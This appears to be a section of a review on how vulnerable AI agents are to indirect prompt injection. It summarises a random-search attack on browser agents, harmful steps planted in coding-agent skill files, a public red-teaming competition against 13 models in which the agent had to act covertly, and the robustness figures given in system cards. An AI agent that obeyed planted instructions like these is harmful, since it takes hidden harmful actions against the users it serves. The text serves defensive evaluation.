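The new generator also has to be trained well. The attacker in *Climbing the Hill* succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra only after practising on weaker models, and the Go attackers also started with weaker opponents. An attack may therefore fail because the attacker was poorly trained rather than because the agent is robust.

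The win rates against KataGo may not carry over to language model agents. KataGo's attackers could play as many games as their computing power allowed, while a company can limit queries and block suspicious accounts. KataGo has to make a move, but an office agent can ask the user before deleting anything. A language model might also learn a general rule, such as ignoring instructions in strangers' emails, whereas KataGo could learn only from examples.

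Other differences favour the attacker. A Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves per turn, while an email can contain almost any text. Go is also purely adversarial, so a program loses nothing by becoming more robust, but an office agent that distrusts every email becomes less useful. Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in open-ended applications than in Go.

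### A small search against browser agents

Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on simulated websites, including a bank and an email service. Saban wrote attacks by hand, based on descriptions in earlier papers. None succeeded in 140 multi-step episodes, excluding a banking task whose correct answer had changed during the experiment. The wording of some of the original attacks had been found with reinforcement learning, so Saban also tried an automated attacker.

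Training AutoInject's full generator would have cost too much, so Saban used the random search that AutoInject's developers had used as a baseline. It worked on two tasks, with five hand-written attacks for each:

1. The search added a random string of tokens to the end of the attack and ran the agent.
2. It scored 1 if the agent followed the planted instruction and 0 if it did not.
3. It then replaced half of the tokens in the best string so far and tried again, up to a limit of five attempts.

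All 50 attempts on each model failed. The experiment cost about $10.

Every attempt scored zero, so the search never had a better string to build on and was in effect guessing at random. AutoInject itself allows far more queries and can also learn from failed attacks. Even if each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would all fail about 37% of the time. Saban warns that the result is a lower bound on what this family of attackers can do, and is not evidence that reinforcement learning can't break these models.

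The same two models were much easier to attack as coding agents. Saban planted harmful steps in skill files, which contain instructions a coding agent follows to do a job. The best hand-written method succeeded in all 40 attempts on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. Averaged over all the methods tried on each model, the success rate was 33.3% on Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% on GPT-5.4.

Saban concludes that safety training has covered browsing much better than coding. The results show that an agent that passes a test in one environment still needs to be tested in another. But some of the gap may come from a difference in how much the agent should trust the text, since it is supposed to follow a skill file but has little reason to obey a notice on a web page.

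### People against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI held with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. In most of the 41 scenarios, the attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action without leaving any sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

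Every model failed at least some of the time, with attacks succeeding on between 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) and 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so people did not seem to be running out of attacks that worked. More capable models were not reliably more robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training affect its robustness more than its general capability does.

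They also reran a sample of successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the others 44–81% of the time, but none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a robust agent only on attacks collected from weaker models will therefore overestimate its robustness.

Unlike most real attackers, the competitors could see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. They did not test attacks that develop over several turns, and they switched off extended reasoning in most models, which may have made those models easier to attack.

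The models date from late 2025, and the competition has run five more times since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan is holding a three-week contest against agents in software that companies deploy, which should be a more realistic test.

### Why a low rate per attempt is not enough

An attacker can usually try more than once. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for rare failures in testing.

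| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An office agent that resists 99.9% of malicious emails will probably fail at least once if it receives 1,000 of them. To keep that risk below 5%, its failure rate would have to be no more than about one in 19,500 emails. A tester would need to see the agent resist roughly 58,000 malicious emails in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

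Real attempts are not independent, so the risk can be lower or higher than the formula suggests. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in the competition, an average of roughly 320 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, people would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke only 13. Some of the difference may come from people concentrating on certain scenarios, but it also suggests that the model was much more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others. The average rate understates the risk for a company whose agent works in one of the more vulnerable scenarios.

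Attackers can also learn from failed attempts and reuse attacks that work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Someone who needs 1,000 attempts to find a working attack email could then send it to many people who use the same agent.

### Rates in recent system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety results, shows how quickly a fixed test can stop being useful. On known attacks planted in connectors, which link a model to services such as email, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000. On stronger attacks in much the same format, aimed at search and function calls, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910. A perfect score on the older attacks did not mean the model could resist improved versions.

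In August 2026, OpenAI added tests against GPT-Red, whose attacks rarely succeeded. The system card reports successful attacks per query to the target, so the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red eventually succeeds could be much higher.

Anthropic's results have also improved quickly. Saban notes that on Anthropic's browser test, which gives the attacker several tries, the attacker broke 49.36% of scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% with Sonnet 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's external prompt-injection benchmark. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again in the September models.

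Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's June system card, gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks in coding, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, the model is very robust against that attacker. If it is the rate per attempt, and the attempts are independent, the attacker would succeed at least once in about 56% of scenarios.
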